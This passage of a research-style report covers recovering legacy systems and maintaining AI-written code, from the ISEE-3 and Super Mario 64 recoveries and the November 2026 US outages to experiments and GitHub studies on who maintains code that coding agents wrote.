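Some recoveries have been far cheaper. In 2014 a group of enthusiasts led by Dennis Wingo and Keith Cowing took control of ISEE-3, a NASA spacecraft launched in 1978 that was about to pass close to Earth. NASA had ended the mission in 1997, later removed the transmitters that could send the spacecraft commands, and judged new ones too expensive. The group raised about $160,000 from the public, tracked down old documents and retired engineers, and reproduced the missing equipment largely in software. They made two-way contact on 29 May, about six weeks after they began fundraising.

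On 2 July they fired ISEE-3's thrusters for the first time since 1987. A longer firing six days later, meant to change the spacecraft's course, failed, apparently because the nitrogen that pushed fuel to the engines had leaked away. They could operate the spacecraft and work out what was wrong with it, but no one could reach it to repair it.

Nintendo never released the source code for *Super Mario 64*, its 1996 game, so players had no documents, only the game's instructions for the console's processor. Unpaid volunteers wrote new source code function by function, compiled each piece with the compiler that Nintendo's programmers had used, and compared the result with the original. If the two differed, they rewrote the piece. In 2019 they published code that compiled into an exact copy of the game, and by the following year other programmers had used it to make a version that ran directly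 on personal computers. This was maintenance in the full sense, because people who had never met the builders had adapted the program to a machine it was not built for.

The volunteers had advantages that the owner of a payment system would lack. Nintendo had compiled most of the game in a way that kept the machine instructions close to the source code, which made reconstruction easier. The game was also finished, so no customer or law required changes while they worked, and nobody suffered if they took another year. Most importantly, they could check every function against the original. An exact match proves that the new code does what the old code did, but not that the old code was right, so the method helps people maintain a system much more than it helps them audit one.

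### The outages of November 2026

Old systems can also break while the people who maintain them are still in their jobs. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, four large American systems failed. None of the official accounts attributes the failures to AI-written code, and the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the FAA's new AI tool played no part in the grounding of flights. The failures are examples of people changing complicated systems that they only partly understand.

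The first outage, on 12 November, left many Microsoft 365 users without email for nearly 24 hours. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden defect in Windows made the servers that connect users to their mailboxes stop responding under heavy load. Three normal conditions coincided that day: some servers were offline for maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers failed, the system automatically passed their connections to others, which then failed too.

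The defect dated from a change that began rolling out in July. Load tests missed it because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The change was itself a fix for an earlier problem, a Microsoft executive said (reported in Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

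The next afternoon the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. It was the longest such stop since September 2001. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router after a failed attempt in October. The technician did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, and he forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

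The people involved knew the network well. L3Harris had maintained it for more than two decades, the technician was experienced, and workers had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Bedford called the weakness a dormant vulnerability in the network's design. It appeared only when new equipment, old equipment and a damaged line were present together.

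Engineers restored the network that evening by cutting off two sites, but the cause is still disputed. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change its software, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says that nobody has asked it to do so and that its device worked as the installer had configured it. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (2026) notes that the FAA's own analysis is still preliminary. On 2 December, Duffy requested an independent investigation.

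JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had its failure on Monday 16 November. It blamed a software bug in its own on-site hardware and has said little else in public. On Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA) lost much of its classified internal network. The agency called this a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the cause was staff repairing security flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News, 2026). By Friday the network appeared to be working again, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

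### How many flights were cancelled

Published counts of cancelled flights range from 4,700 to more than 20,000, mainly because they cover different days and different operators. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives an FAA count of 12,462 for Friday 13 November, including 9,082 cancelled by major airlines. The major-airline figure is close to the 9,132 that International Business Times UK took from data published early on Saturday. The lowest Friday counts, 4,700 and 6,600, come from Patnaha's *Why were thousands of US flights grounded?* (2026) and were probably made before the airlines had finished cancelling flights.

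The rest of the difference comes from the weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives more than 6,600 cancellations for Saturday and just over 1,300 for Sunday. With the FAA's full Friday count, the total is about 20,400, which fits the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than 20,000, cited in *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). With the major airlines' Friday count, the total is about 17,000, somewhat below the three-day figure of 18,000 that Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) quotes from Reuters. A gap of that size is unsurprising because the totals combine data from several providers.

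The best figure for all operators over the three days is about 20,000 cancelled flights. The ground stop did not cause all of them, and the FAA says this about Friday's cancellations. Before the ground stop, airlines had been cancelling an average of 3.4% of US departures. At that rate, they would have cancelled roughly 2,300 of the weekend's flights anyway.

### Whether rushed patches were to blame

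Some officials and experts suspect that the US outages have a common cause. AI models now find security flaws in old software very quickly, and owners rush to fix them before attackers with similar models can exploit them. Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that such rushed repairs had overwhelmed their systems, according to three unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Sun. Stanciuc (2026) repeated the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but noted that her outlet had not verified it. She added that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the same case in public.

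The administration disagreed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that the incidents were related, NDTV reported. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the head of a technology company called coincidence across so many critical systems "statistically improbable". Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common agent was very unlikely but would not rule it out.

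Whether the claim holds depends mostly on the cause each owner has given. It holds up best for the NSA, where Clayton himself blamed the patching, but the link to AI is less certain than the patching. Mother Jones reported that researchers had found the PHP flaw with heavy help from AI, whereas a day after the failure Matishak (2026) wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown whether people or AI had discovered it.

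The FAA's trouble began with a planned replacement of old copper lines, which has no reported link to security patches. A faulty fix caused Microsoft's outage, but the defect dates from July and the company ruled out any role for AI tools. JPMorgan has published too little for outsiders to judge. The evidence therefore supports a role for fast patching, probably of flaws that AI had found, in one of the four failures. It does not support a single cause for all four.

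The strain on maintainers is nonetheless real, particularly for legacy systems. An organisation can leave an old program alone for years while nobody knows where its flaws are. Once AI exposes them, the organisation has to change the program quickly, and any gaps in its staff's understanding start to matter.

### AI as a reader of old code

The many newly found flaws also show that AI can read old code closely enough to notice mistakes that people missed for decades. Finding a flaw requires understanding one part of a program well, but not why the whole program exists.

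*How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes an AI tool that turns the investment bank's old code, including COBOL, into plain-English specifications, which its developers use to write modern replacements. In about five months, the tool processed nine million lines and saved an estimated 280,000 hours of work. That is about 32 lines per hour saved, while a reviewer might read 200 lines an hour, which suggests that understanding old code takes much more work than reading it. The bank found the tool better at explaining old code than at writing efficient modern code. The figures for lines and hours come from the bank, which did not report how often the specifications were wrong.

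AI has done more of the work when the task was narrower. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over a year, mostly to replace one type of identifier with a larger one throughout a huge codebase. A language model generated about 74% of the code changes, and the developers estimated that it halved their total time. Airbnb's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (2025) describes moving about 3,500 test files to a new framework in six weeks, after engineers had estimated that doing it by hand would take a year and a half. A language model converted 97% of the files, and people finished the rest.

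Companies that sell AI now make larger claims. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its tools could shorten COBOL modernisation from years to quarters, mainly by mapping how the parts of an old program depend on one another and recording what they do. Morgan Stanley's experience makes the claim plausible, but Anthropic was describing its own product.

Airbnb could run each converted test, and Google's developers could rely on existing tests and on reviewers who knew the code. An old benefits system may have few tests. A model can detect that the program rounds a payment down, but the code alone may not show whether the rounding is a mistake or implements a rule that a legislature passed in 1987. People who migrate such a system usually run the old and new versions side by side on real cases and investigate each difference, much as the game's volunteers compared their functions with the original.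 Matching the old version preserves its mistakes unless someone knows enough to question them.

### Where the comparison with legacy code breaks down

Legacy cases make AI-built software look harder to recover than it may be. The people who wrote an old program are usually gone, but a firm can often use the same AI that wrote its code to explain and repair it. AI-written code also mostly uses popular languages on current machines, so a team taking it over would not need to search for floppy disks or retired specialists.

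Unlike a human author, however, an AI called back to work on code it wrote normally has no memory of writing it. Unless the firm saved the instructions and the discussion, the model has to work out the code's purpose from the text, as any skilled newcomer would. It reads far faster than a human newcomer, but it can also invent a reason that sounds right. The firm also loses the advantage if the AI is withdrawn.

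In other ways the old cases make recovery look too easy. People wrote legacy code at typing speed, for other people to read. The Social Security Administration took decades to accumulate its 60 million lines, whereas the financial company with the Cursor backlog was adding 250,000 a month. At that pace it would reach 60 million in 20 years, and a larger firm would do so much sooner.

People had once understood most of what these teams recovered, too. The spacecraft enthusiasts could telephone retired engineers, and New Jersey could appeal to people who had written COBOL for a living. Fogbank is the exception. Recovering it took $69 million and years of laboratory work, even though only one fact was missing and the engineers had a sample for comparison.

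The Mario volunteers succeeded without being able to ask the original programmers for help. Their program was small enough for a few people to cover, and its structure followed human habits they could recognise. The closest test of whether people can do the same with AI-written code is to give programmers such code and see what they can change without the AI.

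## Controlled experiments on taking over code written with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that a group of software consultants and academics ran in late 2024 with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting programs without any AI. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn, though on a small scale.

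### Extending a stranger's code without AI

In *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2024) published their hypotheses, their measures and the number of participants they needed before collecting any data. This makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the one they like. The team expected code written with AI to be easier to extend.

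Of the 449 people who signed up, 118 regularly used AI assistants and preferred to work with them. The researchers asked these people to do the first task with AI and 106 others to do it without. To reduce rule-breaking, they let people work in their preferred way, so the first phase was not a randomised comparison. Everyone added a way to search by time to the same program, RecipeFinder, which had about 2,500 lines. This produced 39 valid solutions written with AI and 37 without. The most common AI tools were GitHub Copilot (21 users), ChatGPT (13) and Cursor (9), and nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. The median time on the task was 30.7% shorter with AI.

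In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each of the remaining 225 volunteers one of the first-phase solutions and asked them to extend it again, without using AI, so that the search also covered cost. Seventy-five submitted code that passed the acceptance tests. Of these, 40 had worked on code written with AI and 35 on code written without it.

The researchers measured how long the work took, how productive the developers felt, test coverage (the share of the code that the tests ran) and code quality. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, which employs the lead author.

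| Measure in the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | δ = −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Mean perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | d = −0.21 | 0.37 |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | d = 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | δ = 0.09 | 0.49 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, divided by the spread of the individual results. Cliff's δ runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently the results in one group exceed those in the other. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and none of the p-values here is close to that.

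This result does not show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is more than a fifth of the time the other group took. The plan called for 128 people in the second phase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5). With 75 people, the chance was about 57%, and for a small effect it was 17%. A large penalty for AI-assisted code is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

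A second analysis, which used Bayesian methods to estimate how probable different effects are, left the same uncertainty. If the first developer was a habitual AI user, the second finished an estimated 12.6% sooner, but the plausible range was 45% sooner to 33% later. The one difference that held up was a rise of 0.10 in CodeHealth when habitual users had written the code with AI. The rise was larger, at 0.16, when an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner had written the code.

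The completion times were also noisy. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Developers disagreed about how much to improve the code. One said the actual changes took less than five minutes, while another spent about 13 hours. The table of times leaves out the two thirds of people assigned to the second phase who never submitted a valid solution, so it would not show whether one kind of code made more people give up.

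Developers who extended AI-assisted code more often added long compound conditions, and they made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, against 31% for developers who extended code written without AI. Other flaws were more common in the second group. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest addition was 10,788 lines, though about 90% of it was comments, tests and a styling library.

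Most additions were much smaller. The median addition with AI was 123 lines, about 5% of the finished program, and the rest of the code was nearly the same in both groups. The second developers also seem to have read only part of the program. Reading all 2,500 lines at 200 lines an hour would take more than 12 hours, and most of the developers finished in two or three. This supports the argument that people can change one part of a well-divided program without learning all of it, but this program was already divided into parts before any participant used AI.

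### How well people know code they have just generated

In the second phase both groups took over code from a stranger, so neither started with a program theory. The experiment therefore could not show whether the people who wrote code with AI understood their own code less well. That matters in a withdrawal, because a firm would ask those people for help first.

Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces of code, such as a reversed condition or a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked the participants to find them without help. They had not announced this test, so participants had no special reason to study the code as they produced it.

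| | Code they wrote by hand | Code they made with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

People knew generated code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's code. Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in generated code. The loss was small compared with the time saved, since using the assistant cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15. However, participants were tested in the same session, so even people who would have forgotten the code six months later still remembered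 it.

The column for unseen code is the best guide to taking over an unread system. Participants had a description of what the method should do, and the method was short, yet they missed a third of the errors. More of their guesses were also wrong: 12.7% of the places they marked contained no planted error, compared with 3.4% in the code they had generated. (The unseen code contained five errors and the other pieces four, so the comparison is not exact.)

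People did not always notice that they understood generated code less well. Before the test, 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave the same score to both of their own pieces of code. Ten admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". Participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

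Other experiments have found that the effects of AI tools depend on how people use them. According to summaries by Oertel and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had the AI write the code. Balepur and colleagues found that students who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse than students who used a chatbot on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference overall between 21 developers working with and without AI, but those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it.

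In an experiment on existing code, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants finished their task in about 630 seconds with Copilot and about 1,280 without it, but understood the codebase no better with it. Better tools may improve understanding. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues with a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, against 65.0% for those who had a chatbot in their editor. The result does not show how much the programmers would remember months later without the explanations, but it suggests that a firm could build up some understanding of its code while it still has the AI.

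### Agents building on agents' code

Coding agents leave people much less to do than the assistants in these experiments did. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' code with human code using four benchmarks, collections of programming tasks from real software projects. Each task comes with a description of the problem, the human developers' solution and tests that show whether a new solution works.

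The researchers turned each task into two changes, one built on the other. They deleted the contents of certain functions in a project, keeping only the names and inputs. A language model described what the missing code should do, and an agent rewrote the functions from that description. The researchers kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and had not already solved the original problem. They then asked the same agent to solve that problem twice, once starting from the human developers' functions and once from the agent's. Since the same agent made the second change both times, any consistent difference should come from the code it inherited.

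The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first on human code and then on agent code, for tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
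| FeatBench | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest fall was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer changes spread over several files. Its success rate fell by 13.1 percentage points, a loss of nearly three in ten of its successes. The FeatBench figures mean little because they cover only 16 tasks, so a single task changes the result by about six points. Averaged over the models, success rates fell by 8.2 points on tasks that reorganised code, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes.

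Each agent attempted each task only once, and a second attempt might have gone differently. But chance alone should favour human and agent code about equally often. In the 454 cases where an agent solved the problem on only one version, that version was the human code 64.3% of the time.

To find out why, Patel and colleagues compared the two versions of the inherited code. Standard measures of complexity and length did not predict which version would cause trouble. A better predictor was behavioural drift, their term for when the agent's functions passed the same tests as the human ones but behaved differently in situations the tests did not cover. The drift that mattered was in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. In one project, the human function reported a failed operation to the rest of the program, while the agent's function looked for certain words in the error message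 and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. In another, the human code rejected a request that contained two lists, while the agent's code accepted it and produced a result.

Where agent code had drifted in this way, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Extra length in the second change had a similar effect. But all the measured factors together explained only a small part of the difference in success. In 262 cases, agent code differed from the human code and only the human version led to success. The code difference remained after the second change in 85.9% of these cases, but it directly caused the failed test in only 20.6%. Another language model made these judgements. A person checked 50 of its drift labels and found that 48 correctly separated input or error handling from everything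 else.

The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The agent worked from a generated description, which could leave out something the original function did. The final tests also came from the human project, so an agent could fail them for behaviour that was reasonable but different. The result should still concern an auditor, because the agent's code had passed every existing test and the differences appeared only when something else depended on that code.

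Patel and colleagues had an agent make the second change in both conditions, explaining that testing people would have meant recruiting many developers. They found that agents have more trouble with agents' code than with human code, which matters if a firm loses one model and gives the work to another. They did not test whether people would have the same trouble. A person might notice a strange check and remove it, or might spend longer than an agent looking for an error that the code had hidden.

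### Agents extending their own programs

Two changes are also too few to show how problems accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grew in stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. An agent that ties its first version too closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage the agent had its existing code and the new requirements but no record of its earlier conversation, so it came to its own program much as a newcomer would.

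None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 29 of 196 stages (14.8%). This is a harsh standard, because the agents never saw the tests and an early mistake could count against every later stage. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for each new stage were counted. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, although later stages may have been harder.

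The researchers also measured the code's structure. One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent routes through a function, and SLOC, its number of lines of source code:

mass = CC × √SLOC

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that belongs to functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 25, and ten functions of 9 lines, each with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 25 × √100 = 250, and each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9. Erosion is then 250 / 340, or about 74%. Three versions of Claude Opus averaged between 70% and 76%, while GPT 5.5 averaged 49%.

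Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose during 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also deteriorated less often and by less, but they were different programs, so the comparison is not direct. When the researchers asked the agents to write cleaner code, the programs started out tidier but deteriorated at the same rate.

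It is unclear how much harder such code would be for people to take over. Patel and colleagues found that complexity did not predict where the next agent failed, and Orlanski and colleagues did not ask people to work on the programs. Complicated functions may matter more after ten changes than after one. An engineer can also reorganise a large function before changing it, if she has the time and understands what it must keep doing.

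### Size, time and training

All of these experiments used much less new code than a firm might have to take over. The million-line backlog at the financial services company described earlier is 400 times the size of RecipeFinder, and the error-finding test covered single methods. Patel and colleagues used large real projects, but on average the agents rewrote only three or four functions in them. These experiments cannot show what happens when thousands of generated parts interact and nobody chose the overall design.

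The experiments also ended too soon to show any loss of skill, because participants worked for hours or days and then went back to their ordinary jobs. Bainbridge was concerned about operators who had gone years without controlling a plant, and no experiment has yet kept programmers from writing code for that long.

Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025 and say their study largely predates autonomous coding agents. Newer models could produce code that is easier to take over, but the evidence from successive versions is mixed. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7.

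The participants in the second phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment may have been unusually well prepared to work without AI. Their median age group was 40 to 49, most were professionals, and only two had been habitual AI users. The researchers wrote that their study might be one of the last with many developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected. Programmers who learned with AI from the start might find the same task harder. To maintain the ability to work without AI, the researchers suggested that firms treat developers somewhat like pilots, who sometimes land by hand for practice.

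None of these experiments had people work without AI on a program that agents had written from scratch. Patel and colleagues suggest starting more modestly, by having developers build on agents' code in a small, selected set of tasks.

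## Repository studies and surveys of who maintains AI-written code

The experiments covered hours or days of work. Public software projects can be studied over longer periods because GitHub records the date of every change and the account that made it. In 2026, three research groups used these records to find out who changes agent-written code after a project accepts it. One found that agents repair most of their own faults, while the other two found that people do most of the later work.

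All three groups drew on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. A pull request is a proposal to change a program. It contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the program or reject it. AIDev covers OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. It identifies an agent's pull requests by traces such as the account that opened them or a line naming the agent as co-author.

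### Files, repairs and lines

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, May 2026) compared files that agents had created in 100 fairly popular projects with human-created files from the same projects and period. People made 83.2% of all later commits to the agents' files and 93.0% of those to the human-created files.

In *Who Finishes the Job?* (September 2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett studied only repairs. For each change by an agent, they searched for a later pull request that AIDev labelled as a fix, that edited at least one of the same files and that merged within 30 days. A shared file does not prove that the second change repaired the first, so two of them judged a sample of pairs, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the rest. Duong rechecked 60 pairs that the model had classified as repairs and agreed on 54.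 In 69.6% of repairs, the agent that made the original change also opened the pull request that fixed it.

In November, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked individual lines of code and found that people made 87.7% of the commits that were the first to change or delete a line written by an agent.

| | Sawada and colleagues | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
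|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' code they followed | 508 files | 6,774 merged pull requests | 265,421 lines from 1,467 merged pull requests |
| Later work they counted | All 1,543 commits to the files | 263 repairs | 2,070 commits that first changed a line |
| Time they followed it | At least six months | 30 days | At least five months |
| How they recognised an agent | Name on the commit | Who opened the repairing pull request | Account on the commit |
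| Share of later work by agents | 16.8% | 72.6%, including 3.0% by a different agent | 12.3% |

### Why the shares differ

Rahman and colleagues recounted their data using different time windows and units to see how much these choices matter. The choices mattered most for Devin, the agent to which developers hand over whole tasks. The next table gives the share of later work on Devin's code that agents did.

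| What they counted | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 24.6% | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Changed lines | 11.4% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Follow-up pull requests | 29.9% | 25.5% | 13.7% |

Short windows favour Devin because it returns to its own code quickly, after a median of 2.8 days. Of 20 such changes sampled, 14 continued the original task or did the next in a series of similar tasks, so much of this work was not maintenance. Copilot changed its own code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of the 20 changes sampled were later maintenance.

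Even so, agents' share never rises above 30% in this table. Most of the remaining gap to 69.6% probably comes from counting only repairs, because verified repairs followed only 4.5% of agents' merged changes. If a group of projects merged 1,000 pull requests from Devin, then at the rates in these two studies, later commits would alter about 517 of them within 30 days, but only 37 would get a verified repair, and Devin would open 27 of those repairs. These figures are rough because the rates come from different sets of projects, but they show how Devin could repair most of its own faults while people did most of the other work. Maintenance includes more than repairs, so the wider counts measure it better.

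The search was also more likely to find repairs by agents than by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had agents' pull requests up to 30 July 2025 but human ones only up to 28 June, so they could not find repairs that people made in July. They also missed any repair that someone committed without a pull request.

Counts based on commits have the opposite problem, because Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login and rarely carry a marker. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found one on fewer than 2% of them. Sawada and colleagues left Codex out for this reason. Rahman and colleagues included it and classified commits by account, so they probably counted most of Codex's later work as human. When they also attributed commits that named an agent as co-author to the agent, the human share fell to 83.7%. Every count that includes all kinds of maintenance still attributes most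 later changes to people's accounts, though the exact share is uncertain.

### Whether agents' code needs more work

GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, gave an early warning that AI-assisted code might need more rework. Rahman and colleagues tested this by comparing how soon later commits changed lines written by agents and lines written by humans.

Two of their projects gave opposite results. In wandb/weave, later commits changed 17.2% of the 332 lines written by agents under a developer's supervision and 93.2% of the 296 lines written by people. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73.3% of 30 agent lines and 1.3% of 1,068 human lines. A study of either project alone would have found a large difference in stability between agent and human code, but when the two are combined, the rates are nearly equal, at 21.8% of agent lines (79 of 362) and 21.3% of human lines (290 of 1,364).

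These figures measure how much code changed, not who changed it, but the mix of projects can distort a count of authors in the same way. Of the 20 Copilot changes that Rahman and colleagues sampled, 12 came from a single project.

They therefore ran 88 versions of the comparison, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared code only within the same project. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions and not as long in one. The other 19 showed no clear difference.

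The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects showed people or agents changing Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines from the same project are not independent, since a single commit can change hundreds of them at once. After the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons showed that difference, about as many as chance would produce. One pull request also contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, so it heavily influenced any analysis that counted every line equally.

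The evidence on defects is also mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed a repair within 30 days, against 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Rahman and colleagues found that about one in four later changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code. Sawada and colleagues found that bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to agents' files and 16.8% of commits to human ones. The first result is the most direct measure of how often changes are faulty, but it rests on only 74 repaired agent changes and 95 human ones. All three results are compatible with a modest extra burden, and none suggests a large one. This agrees with the controlled experiment in which developers extended AI-assisted code about as easily as other code.

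Agents' files received about half as many commits as human-created files in their first month, but this may not be a good sign. Sawada and colleagues suggested that the code may be good, that nobody may be using it, or that developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand. The last possibility would matter most if people had to take over maintenance, because the files with the fewest commits would then be the ones they knew least.

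### What a name on a commit can show

People would be in a fairly good position to take over if they did most of this maintenance by hand, but a developer can ask an assistant to write a change and commit it under her own name. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 pull requests that AIDev had classed as human and estimated that 5.5% of such requests showed signs of AI authorship. A check like this would miss assistance that left no trace.

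There may also be a person behind an agent's commit. The tasks that Devin carried out in series usually came from the same requester, and that person may know exactly why the code is there even though their name is not on it. The agents' 12% share therefore doesn't mean that a project without AI could carry on with 88% of its maintenance.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that when a programmer abandons code, an experienced colleague who learned about it while the author was still there often adopts it. When an agent both writes a change and repairs it, no colleague gains that knowledge. The researchers suggest studying what happens to agents' code after the supplier retires the model that wrote it.

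Often nobody has formally checked the original change either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Among reviewed changes in the same project, time under review had no clear effect on whether a change later needed repair, but a change that had taken ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. This does not show that review is useless, because difficult changes may attract both more review and more faults.

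The agents in these studies are also no longer typical. Claude Code opened only 130 of the 6,774 pull requests in the September study. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a market tracker rather than an academic study, attributes 83% of visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code as of 1 December 2026. It measures different agents in different units, so the percentage is rough, but that can't explain such a large change. Newer agents may do a larger share of the maintenance and leave people with less practice.

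### Review and releases

Firms with private code can see more than outside researchers, and a few studies have used company data or interviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers at one company for 28 months. Most of them did not use AI at the start, but AI tools wrote most of their code by the end. During that time, the company introduced a mandate to double output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case. The review load rose in step with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

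Data from one company cannot show how common this is, but following the same people throughout makes it less likely that a change of staff explains the result. The loss also goes beyond missed bugs, because programmers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it. At least two people know something about a change when one person writes it and another reviews it, but possibly nobody does when AI handles both steps.

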